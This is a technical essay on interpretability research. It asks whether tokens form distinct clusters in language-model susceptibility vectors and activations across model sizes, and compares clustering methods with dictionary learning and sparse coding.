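The eigenvalues are 1/2 and 1/3, so the singular values are $1/\sqrt2\approx0.71$ and $1/\sqrt3\approx0.58$. The stronger mode, which we can call the shared mode, adds the two continuations together and weights all three contexts equally. It represents that a full stop leads to either a capital or a newline. The weaker mode, the contrast mode, sets capitals against newlines, giving $x_C$ and $x_N$ opposite weights and $x_E$ a weight of zero. This weight would be zero for any value of $a$, because the ambiguous context doesn't help to distinguish the other two.

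The propensities for $a=b=1/2$ follow from the definitions. Each column heading gives the context pattern and then the token pattern.

| Token and context | Shared, shared | Shared, contrast | Contrast, shared | Contrast, contrast |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Capital after $x_C$ | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.87 | 0.87 |
| Newline after $x_N$ | 0.71 | −0.71 | −0.87 | 0.87 |
| Capital after $x_E$ | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0 | 0 |
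| Newline after $x_E$ | 0.71 | −0.71 | 0 | 0 |

Suppose a small model has learned that capitals and newlines both follow full stops, but doesn't use the earlier text. Its loss on a token is then the same in all three contexts, so its responses in the last two columns are zero. Both kinds of capital get the same vector, and so do both kinds of newline, giving two groups. A better model that uses the earlier text has non-zero responses in those columns. These responses separate the capital after $x_C$ from the capital after $x_E$, and separate the two kinds of newline in the same way, giving four groups.

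In real text, though, contexts come in every degree of ambiguity. If capitals and newlines are equally common overall, a context that leads to a capital with probability $p$ has a weight on the contrast mode proportional to $2p-1$. The better model would then spread the capitals out along a line, with no natural place to divide them. Similarly, researchers found that a much larger model, when deciding where to break lines, represents line length along a smooth curve. A new response can therefore split a group or spread it out, depending on whether the probabilities take a few separate values or a continuous range.

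The table also shows a weakness in the theory. Gordon and colleagues explain clusters mainly by the responses $\chi_{\alpha\alpha}$, which pair a mode's context pattern with its own token pattern, and they expect the decomposition to be useful when these pairs dominate. But a capital after $x_C$ and a newline after $x_N$ have the same values, 0.71 and 0.87, for the two pairs of this kind. They differ only in the mixed pairs, shown in the middle columns. The number of mixed pairs also grows quickly, since a token that involves five context patterns and five token patterns has 25 non-zero propensities.

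### From one dominant pattern to many

A cluster forms most easily when its tokens share one strong pattern and the model responds strongly to it. The other terms in the sum then scatter the tokens only a little.

Suppose the responses to different patterns have length 1 and are at right angles. Every token in a group has one shared pattern with weight 3, plus $m$ other patterns whose weights are randomly 1 or −1. The squared distance between two members averages $2m$, with a standard deviation of $2\sqrt m$. The squared distance between a member and an outsider that lacks the shared pattern averages $2m+9$. When $m=2$, the averages are 4 and 13, a gap of 3.2 standard deviations. When $m=30$, they are 60 and 69, a gap of only 0.8 standard deviations.

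Noisy coordinates obscure a fixed difference in the same way, but every coordinate in this example is exact, so the tokens do differ in 30 respects. Pythia-14M has 31 dimensions after row-centring, so 30 patterns at right angles to each other would barely fit.

Patterns that are simply present or absent can break up a cluster even if the resulting groups are perfectly sharp. Six independent yes-or-no patterns give $2^6=64$ combinations. The average cluster in Pythia-14M has 976 tokens, and if each pattern divides these in half, the fragments shrink quickly:

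| Yes-or-no patterns | Groups | Tokens per group | Neighbours outside the group, at least |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0 | 1 | 976 | 0 |
| 2 | 4 | 244 | 0 |
| 4 | 16 | 61 | 0 |
| 5 | 32 | 30 or 31 | 15 |
| 6 | 64 | 15 or 16 | 30 |

The last column follows from the graph, in which each token has 45 nearest neighbours. A token in a group of 16 has only 15 other members to connect to, so at least 30 of its neighbours are outside the group. The search also treats any set of fewer than 20 tokens as isolated points. New patterns would therefore raise the count at first, from 1 to 16 in this example, and lower it later.

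The search can still return all 976 tokens as a single cluster if their shared pattern is much stronger than the six new ones, because the fragments are then closer to each other than to anything else. This doesn't work when the shared pattern isn't especially strong.

Suppose "closing quote" is one of six equally strong patterns that occur in every combination in the text. Each of the 64 combinations is a point, linked to the six others that differ from it in one pattern. The 32 combinations with a closing quote, which a person would call a clear group, have 32 links to the outside and a volume of 192, so their conductance is 0.17.

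The search would never produce it as a candidate, because a random walk from a seed ranks combinations by how many patterns differ from the seed, so every candidate set is a ball around the seed. The lowest conductance among these balls is 0.31, for a set of 32 combinations with no pattern common to all of them. Yet the data are completely regular, and a dictionary of six atoms would describe them exactly.

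### Patterns too rare for the sample

A larger model may also respond to patterns that are too rare to form clusters. A pattern that occurs once in 20,000 tokens should appear about 39 times in the sample of 780,000, fewer than the 45 neighbours each token must have. Even if all 39 tokens had identical vectors, each would have at least seven neighbours from outside the group.

This makes the group harder to find, but clustering could still find it. Links within a tight group have a strength close to 1, and links to neighbours at the edge of the list have a strength of about 0.37. With 38 strong links and seven weak ones, the conductance would be only about 0.06, provided that few tokens outside the group have its tokens in their own neighbour lists. The minimum cluster size is a firmer limit. A pattern that occurs less than once in 39,000 tokens has fewer than 20 expected examples, so it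 can usually form a cluster only together with other patterns.

A pattern's rarity does not weaken its effect on the tokens that follow it. For a token that follows exactly one context, the context weight is $1/\sqrt{q(x)}$. If the context has a probability of one in a million, this weight is 1,000, which cancels the factor of 0.001 in the model's response to the mode. A rare pattern can therefore move a few tokens out of an existing cluster without giving the search enough examples for a new one.

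### Quanta: skills in order of use

*The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling* (Michaud, Liu and colleagues, 2023) proposes a more specific version of the idea that larger models learn rarer patterns, called the quantization hypothesis. It supposes that a model's knowledge consists of separate *quanta*, such as a fact or the ability to continue a numbered list, and that a model either has a quantum or lacks it. Models learn the most frequently used quanta first, and a larger model has room for more of them. Quanta are skills of the model rather than patterns in the text, as modes are, but both ideas link frequency to importance.

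If the $k$-th most used quantum helps with a share of tokens proportional to $k^{-(\alpha+1)}$, a model with the first $n$ quanta has an avoidable loss proportional to $n^{-\alpha}$. If each quantum takes a fixed number of parameters, $n$ grows in proportion to model size. Many sudden improvements on single skills then add up to the smooth decline in loss that researchers observe as models grow.

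Michaud and colleagues first tested this on artificial data with 500 subtasks, some far more frequent than others. In each subtask, a network had to determine whether a particular set of three input bits contained an odd number of ones. Wider networks solved more subtasks, roughly from most to least frequent, and each subtask had its own minimum network size below which networks failed to solve it.

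The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling looked for quanta in real text using 10,000 tokens that the smallest Pythia model available at the time predicted with high confidence. That model has 19 million non-embedding parameters. The paper computed the gradient of the loss for each token and grouped tokens whose gradients pointed in similar directions, assuming that similar gradients indicate similar mechanisms. Many of the 400 clusters were coherent. When every token in a cluster was the same, there was usually a consistent reason why it followed from its contexts. One of the more abstract clusters contained different numbers that each continued a sequence.

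The sizes of these clusters fell with rank at a slope of about −1.24, compared with the −1.08 predicted by the model's scaling law. Michaud and colleagues estimated the slope's uncertainty at 0.2 or more, so the agreement is loose. They applied the method only to this one model because it requires so much computation, so their results don't show how the number of clusters changes with model size.

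The predicted slope still gives a rough estimate of how many clusters frequency alone would allow. With $\alpha=0.083$, the value measured for the Pythia models, the 1,000th quantum would help predict about one token in 22,000. In a sample of 780,000 tokens, only about 770 quanta would have at least 46 examples, and about 1,670 would have at least 20. A search of this sample could therefore find at most a thousand or so quanta, however many the model had learned. These figures assume one quantum per token and the natural mix of text, whereas Gordon and colleagues' sample gives 13 sources equal weight.

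Suppose the smallest model has learned 1,000 quanta and a model with 100 times as many parameters has learned 100,000. The larger model's quanta would cover 63% of all uses instead of 46%. Nearly all of the 99,000 new quanta would be too rare to form their own clusters. If each token depends on a single quantum, the new quanta would apply to tokens for which the small model had learned nothing useful, so they would not change the old clusters. The number of clusters would stay about the same or rise slightly.

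New patterns can lower the count only if they act on tokens that already belong to clusters. The best evidence that they do comes from the losses of individual tokens. Michaud and colleagues compared Pythia models of different sizes on about 10 million tokens. For some tokens, the loss fell abruptly at one model size, as expected if a single skill had been missing. For most, it fell at several sizes. They call these tokens *polygenic*, by analogy with traits that depend on many genes, and say that their clustering's assumption of one quantum per token is probably unrealistic. They also acknowledge that gradual improvement could mean that learning is smooth and that there are no separate skills.

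### Stepwise learning in more recent models

Michaud and colleagues had only one trained model per size and noted that some of the abrupt drops could be noise. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Smooth Scaling Laws Hide Stepwise Token Learning*, provide better evidence on this point. They recorded token losses in more than 110 training runs, with models of up to 6 billion parameters, and fitted each token's loss with an S-shaped curve:

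$$\ell_i(a)\approx \ell_i^{\text{post}}+\Delta_i\big[1-\sigma(\lambda_i(a-\tau_i))\big]$$

where $\sigma$ is the logistic function. The variable $a$ can be the number of training steps, the amount of data or the size of the model. The loss falls by $\Delta_i$ around the point $\tau_i$, and $\lambda_i$ determines how abrupt the fall is. For the examples they show, the fall came at a similar time in three training runs with different random seeds, so chance is unlikely to explain it.

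To study model size, they trained 60 models of about 400 million to 6 billion parameters on 10 billion tokens each. The steps occurred at widely different sizes. They could closely reconstruct how fast the total loss fell from the distribution of these sizes and one average shape for the step. During training, models learned frequent tokens before rare ones, and tokens predictable from a short context before those that need a long one. This supports the idea that growth adds rarer and more complicated patterns. However, four of the six Pythia models in the cluster study are smaller than any in this comparison.

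One dominant step per token seems to conflict with the several improvements that Michaud and colleagues saw. Part of the difference comes from the method, since fitting a single S-curve can reveal only one step. Wang and colleagues also assume that a token becomes easy to predict only once the model has learned all the regularities needed to predict it. On that assumption, a token can depend on many patterns and still show one sharp drop in loss, so its loss curve would be a poor guide to how mixed its susceptibility vector is.

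Another recent theory doesn't assume separate skills. Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues (2026) argue in *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language* that more data lets a model use words further back in the text. Correlations between tokens $n$ positions apart weaken as $n^{-\beta}$, while the sampling noise in a dataset of $P$ tokens shrinks as $P^{-1/2}$. The usable context therefore grows as $P^{1/(2\beta)}$. The theory predicted how fast the loss fell with more data for small models trained on children's stories and on Wikipedia articles.

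The result concerns the amount of training data, which was the same for all the Pythia models, about 300 billion tokens. But larger networks tend to learn more from the same data. If this lets them use words farther back in the text, each token's vector would reflect more context patterns, whether or not quanta exist. Cagnetta and colleagues also cite two studies in which loss follows a power law even though the data contain no power law, so the smooth scaling of the Pythia models is not strong evidence for quanta.

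### When more patterns lower the count

On its own, the idea that larger models respond to more modes predicts *more* clusters. Gordon and colleagues write that a model separates tokens according to the modes it understands. A model that understands more modes should therefore make finer distinctions, such as separating capital letters that follow different kinds of sentence. For the number of clusters to fall instead, the added modes must meet several conditions.

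For the new patterns to explain the blurring, they have to affect tokens that already belong to clusters, and the responses must be strong enough to compete with the pattern that holds each cluster together. Their propensities must also vary continuously, or occur in so many combinations that the fragments become too small for the search to find. The clusters lost in this way must outnumber any that the new patterns create.

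Language probably meets some of these conditions. A closing quote can occur in dialogue or code, after a long or short sentence, in formal or informal text, and a good model may use all of this context. Patterns learned late are also very rare, which would limit the number of new clusters. This fits the finding that most patterns in the larger models' clusters had already appeared in Pythia-14M. If the larger models had mainly split old groups into large, clean subgroups, the researchers should have seen more clusters.

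The cluster counts for two models also favour this explanation over unreliable distances. Pythia-70M has far fewer clusters than Pythia-31M but the same number of components, so extra coordinates cannot have caused the drop. Extra responses could have, but so could worse sampling.

The counts above 70 million parameters are harder to explain because they show no steady decline, even though the models' losses keep improving and the models presumably keep learning new patterns. Splitting and blurring might happen to balance at these sizes, but an explanation that allows any balance between them could fit almost any series of counts.

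The central premise is also untested. Gordon and colleagues did not measure the responses $\chi_{\alpha\beta}$ in any of the models, and could not do so directly, because computing the modes requires the full distribution of next tokens. They cite earlier work showing that responses to simple patterns grow as a 3-million-parameter model trains, but this does not establish that responses grow with model size.

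The sampler's settings may also have affected the number of visible modes. Chen and Murfet show that, under certain assumptions, estimates of the learning coefficient miss modes below a threshold set by the inverse temperature. If the same holds for susceptibilities, the two largest models may appear to respond to more patterns partly because their higher inverse temperature let the sampler detect weaker ones.

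## The opposing evidence: groups found in the activations of larger models

All three explanations for the drop in clusters concern susceptibility vectors, which researchers have to estimate by sampling weights. One pass of a text through the model gives its activations exactly, so sampling error cannot scatter similar tokens. Activation vectors are also much longer, with 3,584 entries per layer in Qwen2-7B compared with 410 in the susceptibility vectors for Pythia-1.4B. If tokens still form clear groups in activations from models 5 to 50 times the size of Pythia-1.4B, then neither long vectors nor large models rule out clustering.

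### A thousand groups in BERT

In *Discovering Latent Concepts Learned in BERT*, Dalvi, Khan and colleagues (2022) clustered the activations of a 12-layer version of BERT, a Google model from 2018 that learned to fill in missing words. They started with 250,000 sentences of news and removed function words, words that occurred only once and words that occurred more than 10 times, which left about 210,000 tokens. For each layer they used Ward's method, which starts with every token as its own group and repeatedly merges the two groups whose merger adds least to the total squared distance between tokens and the centres of their groups. They stopped at 1,000 groups.

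Three annotators examined 279 of the final layer's groups and found 243, or 87.1%, meaningful. Some of the distinctions were subtle. For example, decimal numbers in percentages and in sums of money formed separate groups. One undesirable group combined mothers, aunts and grannies with housekeepers and maids.

Removing common words makes this result stronger than it looks. The average group has 210 tokens, so if no word occurs more than 10 times, a group of that size contains at least 21 different words. Spelling still contributed to the grouping, since in 23% of the groups at least 90% of the tokens shared a casing pattern, such as an initial capital.

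Dalvi and colleagues chose the number 1,000 by hand to avoid very large and very small groups, after two standard methods for choosing the number had given unreliable results. It therefore reflects little about BERT itself. The annotators also considered merging groups with their nearest siblings, and in 142 of 187 cases the merged group was meaningful too, so a smaller number of groups might have looked just as good.

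Ward's method also needs memory that grows with the square of the number of tokens. It takes about 400 gigabytes for 200,000 vectors, so the 780,000 tokens of the Pythia study would need about 6 terabytes. Yu, Garg and colleagues (2026) say in *Vector Quantized Latent Concepts* that k-means can handle far more data than Ward's method, but its groups may be less coherent.

### K-means on a model with 7 billion parameters

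An informal experiment from 2026 applied k-means to the activations of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a chat model from Alibaba. The researcher ran 50,000 documents from the Pile through the model and recorded nearly 25 million activations at layer 20. After subtracting the mean and scaling each vector to length 1, they divided a random sample of a million into 64 clusters. They then split every cluster in two, five times over, which gave 2,048 clusters.

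Even the 64 large clusters had recognisable themes, such as adjectives, place names and biomedical terms. A cluster of nouns split into physical and abstract things, and then into objects, spaces, concepts and groups of people. Not every split made sense; for example, the first division of the verbs put "is", "was" and "are" on both sides. But at the finest level, "in" had separate clusters for its uses after a verb, in medical text and at the start of a sentence. The best clusters in Pythia-14M also distinguish uses of a single token.

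To test whether the clusters were coherent, the researcher used another language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, as a judge. In each of 500 trials, the judge received two sets of 20 text snippets, each snippet with one token marked. One set held the 20 snippets closest to the centre of a single cluster, and the other held one snippet from each of 20 different clusters. The judge had to pick the single-cluster set and was right about 97% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The sampling error is less than one percentage point.

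Features from a sparse autoencoder scored only about 79% on the same test, but the comparison favors the clusters. Each of the 64 clusters had about 161,000 candidate snippets, and the judge saw the best 20. Each feature had only about 39 candidates, so the judge saw about half of them, including weak and probably less typical examples.

A high score shows that the snippets near a cluster's centre have something in common, but not that there is a gap between one cluster and the next. Suppose the activations lay evenly along a straight line, ordered by how formal the text is. K-means with 64 centres would cut the line into 64 equal pieces, with only $1/64^2$ of the variance left inside them, so the clusters would account for 99.98% of the variance even though the data have no groups. Snippets from the middle of one piece would be about equally formal, while the decoys would range from legal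 prose to chat messages, so the judge would probably do well. The score on the Qwen clusters was also nearly perfect at every level from 64 to 2,048, which makes the test useless for deciding how many clusters the model has.

The researcher also checked whether the clusters affect the model's output. They replaced the activation of a prompt's last token with one pointing towards a cluster's centre, at the original distance from the mean of the data. After "import java", the centre of a cluster for the token "org" made the model continue with a package name beginning with "org". When the prompt was an unfinished sentence, the centre of a cluster of final full stops made the model start a new sentence. Qwen can therefore use these average vectors as if they were real activations, at least in the two examples shown. But the activation of a single "org" token might have had the same effect, so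 this too is weak evidence for separate groups.

### Density peaks from 7 to 70 billion parameters

K-means and Ward's method return as many groups as the researcher asks for. *Exemplar Partitioning for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Rumbelow, 2026) uses a fixed distance instead. Each activation joins the region of the nearest stored example if it is within that distance, and otherwise becomes a new example. But the number of regions still depends on the distance chosen, and ranged from 226 to 18,674 in the chat version of Gemma 2 2B.

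The density peaks that Doimo and colleagues study depend less on such a choice. Their method estimates how crowded the data are around each point $i$ as

$$\rho_i=\frac{k}{N\,V_i}$$

where $N$ is the number of points, $k$ is 16, and $V_i$ is the volume of a ball that reaches to the point's 16th neighbour. This volume depends on the number of dimensions. Instead of projecting the activations onto a few directions, Doimo and colleagues estimate their intrinsic dimension from the ratios between neighbour distances and use it to calculate the volume.

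Chance can produce small peaks, so the method compares the density at each peak with the density at the saddle, the densest point on the border with a neighbouring peak. If the difference is not statistically significant, it merges the two peaks. A single smooth cloud should then give roughly one peak rather than 64, which makes this method much better suited than k-means to detecting real groups.

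Doimo and colleagues applied it to Llama 2 (7, 13 and 70 billion parameters), Llama 3 (8 and 70 billion) and Mistral (7 billion). They used 9,181 multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a knowledge test with 57 subjects, and analysed only the last token of each prompt. The prompts follow a template, so this token is presumably always the same. If so, the groups can't come from differences in the token itself.

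With five solved examples in the prompt, Llama 3 8B had 60 to 70 peaks in the first half of its layers, close to the number of subjects. Without examples it had fewer than 40, and so did a version that had been through *fine-tuning*, extra training on questions of this kind. After layer 16 the number fell to between 10 and 20. In the layers where peaks and subjects matched best, the prompts with five examples gave these results:

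| Model | Layer | Peaks | Peaks with over 80% from one subject |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Llama 3 8B | 4 | 77 | 75 |
| Llama 3 70B | 7 | 69 | 53 |
| Mistral 7B | 5 | 53 | 43 |

The larger Llama model has nearly as many peaks as the smaller one, though fewer of them are pure. In the second half of the network, the larger model's groups are clearer. The later layers tend to group questions by the letter of the answer, and fine-tuning makes these groups sharper. In the fine-tuned Llama 3 8B, four or five large peaks held more than 70% of the questions, and in most of these peaks almost all the questions had the same answer letter. With five examples instead of fine-tuning, a single peak held 70% of the questions in the last layers. Llama 3 70B with five examples had five large peaks, and in four of them over 90% of the questions had the same answer letter.

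This is the best evidence in the activation studies against the idea that groups generally blur as models grow. It also weakens the simplest version of the distance explanation. The activations in these models have thousands of entries, but their estimated intrinsic dimension is only between 4 and 22 in most layers. Long vectors are therefore no obstacle if most of their entries vary together. Sampling noise in a susceptibility vector could be a greater obstacle, because it can add variation that the entries do not share.

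But the subject groups may partly reflect the solved examples in the prompts. These come from a collection with only five per subject, so two prompts about chemistry probably contain the same five in a different order. Without examples, the peaks match the subjects much less closely. On the adjusted Rand index, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is a perfect match, Llama 3 8B scores 0.82 with five examples and less than 0.27 with none.

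The questions also have few natural groupings beyond their 57 subjects and four answer letters, while ordinary text contains thousands of patterns. A model could keep all the subject groups and lose many of the finer ones that Gordon and colleagues found. The method may be hard to extend to ordinary text because density estimates become more sensitive to errors in distance as the intrinsic dimension rises. In 16 dimensions, a 5% error in a distance changes the estimated density by a factor of about 2.2. Doimo and colleagues consider density estimates reliable up to 15 or 20 dimensions, but the intrinsic dimension in their fine-tuned Llama 3 8B reached 21.

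### Stable regions

Groups can also show up in how a model responds to changes in its activations. Janiak, Karwowski and colleagues (2024), in *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs*, took the last-token activations $A$ and $B$ of two prompts after the first layer and moved from one to the other in 50 small steps. At each step they let the remaining layers $F$ process the mixed activation and measured how far the final activation had moved:

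$$d(\alpha)=\big\lVert F\big(A+\alpha(B-A)\big)-F(A)\big\rVert,\qquad 0\le\alpha\le1$$

Dividing by $d(1)$ makes every curve run from 0 to 1. If the output changes evenly, the slope is 1 throughout. If the output changes only in one jump that spans a tenth of the path, the slope there is 10. Janiak and colleagues measured the sharpness of the boundary by the steepest slope.

The two prompts in one pair began "The house at the end of the street was" and ended with either "very" or "in". The output of Qwen2-0.5B barely changed at first, jumped, and then barely changed again, as if the two activations lay in separate stable regions. For "a cloud of mist" and "a cloud of dust", the output changed at a nearly constant rate, which Janiak and colleagues take to mean that both activations lie in one region.

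They then tested 1,000 pairs of unrelated ten-token prompts from English books on Qwen2 and OLMo models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters. The median steepest slope was higher in larger models and rose during training. The curves were almost straight in untrained models, so training must create the regions.

Sharper boundaries don't imply fewer regions or clearer clusters. The average curve can become steeper because existing boundaries sharpen or because new ones appear, and Janiak and colleagues did not count the regions. They noticed that similar and dissimilar prompts behaved more alike in the larger Qwen2 models, and suggest that more capable models make more precise predictions even for very similar prompts. If a larger model puts "mist" and "dust" in different regions, it is making finer distinctions, which would fit the idea that larger models respond to more patterns.

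Stable regions do not require gaps in the data either. A network could have sharp boundaries that run through a dense cloud of tokens, just as a thermostat switches at one temperature even though temperatures vary smoothly.

Janiak and colleagues saw similar behaviour in several other model families, including Pythia, but not in Gemma. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026), in *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs*, later found such plateaus in six models with 1.7 to 9 billion parameters, including Gemma 2 9B. They rotated an activation towards directions such as "gender" or "wealth", obtained by comparing matched prompts, and measured how far they could rotate it before the output changed by a set amount.

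An even mixture of two such directions had to be slightly stronger than either one alone. In their model of the response, if the two directions are equally sensitive, the mixture needs to be $2^{1/2-1/p}$ times as strong, so there is no difference when $p=2$. They measured $p\approx2.3$ for directions like those for gender and wealth, which means the mixture needs to be about 5% stronger, and $p\approx2$ for random directions. The effect is small, but it suggests that particular directions shape the edges of the plateaus. Stable regions are therefore compatible with the view that activations are sums of features, and do not favour clusters over dictionaries.

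### Comparisons with data that have no groups

Repeating an analysis on artificial data without groups is the obvious way to answer the objection about continuous clouds. *Language Model Activations Inhabit Privileged Error-Correcting Basins* (Finlayson, Pernice et al., 2026) does this for the boundaries between stable regions in Llama 3.1 8B, OLMo 3 7B and Qwen 3 8B. It uses three kinds of artificial activation. The simplest kind has random directions, and lengths whose mean and variance match those of real activations. The second kind shuffles each coordinate's values among real activations, which preserves the coordinate's distribution but destroys its relations with the other coordinates. The third kind comes from a normal distribution with the same mean and covariance as the real activations.

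They moved between pairs of activations along a circle, which kept the vector's length constant, and measured how fast the output changed. Pairs of real activations usually had a barrier between them, a stretch of fast change with slower change on either side, while pairs of shuffled or normally distributed activations generally had none. The height of the barrier separated real from artificial pairs with an AUROC of 0.938 to 0.996, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

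Real activations therefore have structure that their mean and covariance do not capture. But the pairs came from random tokens in random documents, so the result would be the same if every token had its own region. Better evidence for shared regions comes from a smaller experiment on Llama 3 8B Instruct, in which activations from refusals fell on one side of a boundary and activations from compliant answers on the other, although this division is very coarse.

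The same artificial data would make a good test of the Qwen clusters. A researcher could draw a million normal vectors with the covariance of the real activations, run the same recursive k-means on them, and compare the results. Artificial vectors have no text for a judge to rate, so the comparison would need a geometric measure, such as conductance, or the density halfway between neighbouring centres relative to the density at the centres. Explained variance would be a poor choice. In an informal test on Pythia-70M, k-means with thousands of centres explained 72 to 87% of the variance in activations, and a first run on random data, which that test's author had not yet checked, gave about the same result.

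### Groups that only share a token

Clusters can also look coherent because they collect copies of one word. A judge who sees 20 marked copies of "in" beside 20 different words can pick the real set without reading the context. A harder decoy test would use the same token in both sets, with 20 uses of "in" from the medical cluster as the real set and 20 from other clusters as the decoy. If accuracy fell from 97% to near 50%, that would show the judge had been relying on the token alone.

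Where human labels exist, researchers can use a simpler baseline. *To Word Senses and Beyond* (2024) compares clusters of BERT activations with a grouping that puts each dictionary word in its own cluster, regardless of context. If the BERT clusters match the human labels no better than this baseline does, using context has not improved the grouping.

On AxBench, a benchmark for detecting concepts in short texts, Gemma 2 2B's activations gave little advantage over a baseline classifier that uses only which words a text contains. For each of 500 concepts, Rumbelow chose the region of the model's activation space that best separated texts with the concept from texts without it. On new texts, the chosen regions reached an average AUROC of 0.937. The word classifier reached 0.931, though it had more help from labelled examples.

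Gordon and colleagues included a control of this kind when they matched their susceptibility clusters to sparse autoencoder features. A matched feature was active on at least 80% of a cluster's sampled tokens and, in nearly every case, on less than 5% of the tokens in random clusters. But random clusters are as weak a baseline here as in their conductance test, because a feature that only detects the word "and" would pass. An untrained network would be another useful control. Its activations carry information about the current token, so they could form clusters of identical words even though the network has learned nothing.

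The objection seems to matter more for some models than for others. In *From Directions to Regions*, Shafran, Ronen and colleagues (2026) divided the activations of Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B into 1,000, 8,000 or 32,000 regions. They classed a region as narrow if it centred on a specific token or word pattern and as broad if it covered a theme, such as film genres. As the number of regions increased, Gemma's became mostly narrow, but most of Llama's stayed broad even at 32,000. Shared tokens alone therefore can't explain Llama's groups.

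### Clear themes, missing details

The clusters in the larger Pythia models were also readable, but there were fewer of them. High coherence scores for activation clusters are therefore compatible with the Pythia result, because a model's broad groups can stay distinct while many finer ones blur.

The regions of Shafran and colleagues allow a direct test of how much detail the groups preserve. Their method describes an activation by the centre of its region and a position inside it:

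$$x\approx\mu_k+W_k z$$

Here $\mu_k$ is the centre of region $k$, the columns of $W_k$ are ten directions specific to that region, and $z$ gives how far the activation lies along each direction. If only the centre were used, the method would be close to k-means.

To find out where Gemma 2 2B stores particular facts, the researchers selected parts of this description and tested whether changing them altered the model's answers as expected. For the continent, country and language associated with an entity, the centres alone did about as well as the full description, with 86% accuracy for continents either way. On multiple-choice questions, where the model has to keep track of the correct option's position, accuracy was 80% with the full description but only 39% with the centres alone. The region an activation belongs to was therefore enough to identify a continent, but most of the information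 about the option's position lay in the directions inside the regions.

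## The case for dictionary learning

Clusters of susceptibility vectors may lose detail as the region centres in Gemma 2 2B did. This is one reason to try dictionary learning, which Gordon and colleagues suggest for the larger Pythia models. Dictionary learning describes each token's vector as a sum of atoms instead of giving it a single label, so a pattern could remain visible even if it doesn't dominate any group of tokens.

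### Fifteen kinds of token from six atoms

This example uses six atoms of length 1 in four dimensions. Atoms 1, 2 and 3 lie in one plane, at angles of 120° to each other. Atoms 4, 5 and 6 have the same arrangement in a second plane, at right angles to the first. Every token is the sum of two different atoms, which gives 15 kinds of token, all equally common.

K-means with six centres has to put these 15 kinds into six groups. This is one of the divisions with the lowest possible error:

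| Group | Kinds of token |
|---|---|
| A | 1+4, 1+5, 4+5, 1+3 |
| B | 2+5, 2+6, 5+6, 1+2 |
| C | 3+4, 3+6, 4+6, 2+3 |
| D | 1+6 |
| E | 2+4 |
| F | 3+5 |

No group corresponds to an atom. Of the five kinds that contain atom 1, three are in group A, one is in group B and one is the only member of group D. Group A also includes 4+5, which doesn't contain atom 1. The centre of group A is a mixture of 0.75 of atom 1, 0.25 of atom 3 and 0.5 each of atoms 4 and 5. The six centres leave 41% of the variance unexplained. Fifteen centres would reduce the error to zero, but the labels would not show that 1+4 and 1+5 have an atom in common.

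*Sparse coding* is the step that finds the weights for a given set of atoms. If the weights can't be negative and the penalty on them is very small, each token gets a weight of almost exactly 1 on its two atoms and zero on the other four. Six atoms therefore reproduce the data that six centres could not. Each atom occurs in a third of the tokens, while each kind makes up only a fifteenth, so a method that learns atoms has five times as many examples of each atom as a method that learns kinds has of each kind.

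Sparse coding assumes the atoms are known, and finding them is harder. According to the Stanford AI Lab, the classical algorithm K-SVD alternates between choosing a few atoms for each sample and adjusting the atoms to fit the samples that use them.

### When the atoms can be recovered

Dictionary learning is an NP-hard problem, as *DB-KSVD* (2025) notes, so nobody expects an algorithm that solves every case efficiently. Proofs that a method finds the true atoms cover only favourable data. For example, *Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs* (2025) assumes that each data point contains few features, that features rarely occur together, and that their directions are nearly orthogonal. Without such conditions, isolating single features becomes much harder and can be impossible.

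The first and last of these conditions depend on each other. Let $\mu$ be the largest absolute cosine between any two atoms. A classical result says that, in data without noise, minimising the sum of the absolute weights finds the right atoms whenever a vector uses at most $K$ of them and

$$K<\frac12\Big(1+\frac1\mu\Big).$$

The more similar the atoms, the fewer of them a vector may contain. There is also a limit on how dissimilar they can be. For $N$ atoms in $n$ dimensions,

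$$\mu\ \ge\ \sqrt{\frac{N-n}{n(N-1)}}.$$

Row-centring removes one dimension from a susceptibility vector, so $n$ is one less than the number of components. With a dictionary of 5,000 atoms, the two formulas give these upper limits on what the classical result could guarantee:

| Model | Dimensions | Atoms per token, at most |
|---|---:|---:|
| Pythia-14M | 31 | 3 |
| Pythia-70M | 55 | 4 |
| Pythia-160M | 157 | 6 |
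| Pythia-1.4B | 409 | 11 |

Longer vectors help dictionary learning because they leave more room for clearly distinct atoms, although they make Euclidean distances less reliable if the extra entries are mostly noise. They help less if many components respond alike, because the vectors then fill far fewer than 409 dimensions.

The guarantee is sufficient but not necessary. In the six-atom example, $\mu$ is 0.5, so the formula covers only one atom per token, but sparse coding works with two because the weights are non-negative and no two atoms have a positive cosine. *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) proves a related result for SAEs. If no two feature directions have a positive cosine and the autoencoder is wide enough, it can recover the true features completely as the chance that a given feature is inactive approaches 1. At lower sparsity, features can shrink or vanish from the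 code.

The example fails if the weights can be negative. Atoms 1, 2 and 3 add up to zero, so the sum of atoms 1 and 3 equals minus atom 2, and sparse coding would represent it with atom 2 alone.

Features that occur together are a separate problem. Dorrell derives conditions that the optimal atoms must meet for any data, without assuming that a sparse process generated the data. Two strongly correlated features can still be stable if they also switch off together. If two features point in similar directions and at least one of them is always on, the dictionary tends to merge them. Features are stable if, whenever one is off, the others still cover their full range. The six atoms meet this condition, because among the ten kinds of token without atom 1, each of the other atoms is sometimes present and sometimes absent.

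The remaining conditions are enough examples and low noise. Suppose each measured vector has an independent error with standard deviation $s$ in each of $H$ coordinates, and an atom contributes a vector of length $a$. Even someone who knew which $m$ tokens contain the atom, and had removed everything else, could estimate its direction only up to an error of about

$$\frac{s}{a}\sqrt{\frac{H}{m}}.$$

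With 410 coordinates and $a=8s$, 976 examples would give the direction to within about 5 degrees, but 20 examples would leave an error of about 30 degrees.

Once the direction is known, noise obscures the difference between two groups much less than it does when comparing distances. The noise along one direction has standard deviation $s$ however many coordinates there are, so two groups whose patterns lie $8s$ apart differ by 8 standard deviations along the line between them. In the same data, with 410 coordinates, the gap in squared distances was only 1.1 standard deviations. However, having more candidate atoms makes it more likely that one will fit the noise by chance. With 5,000 atoms, the largest chance fit is about $4s$, so sparse coding will often miss contributions smaller than that.

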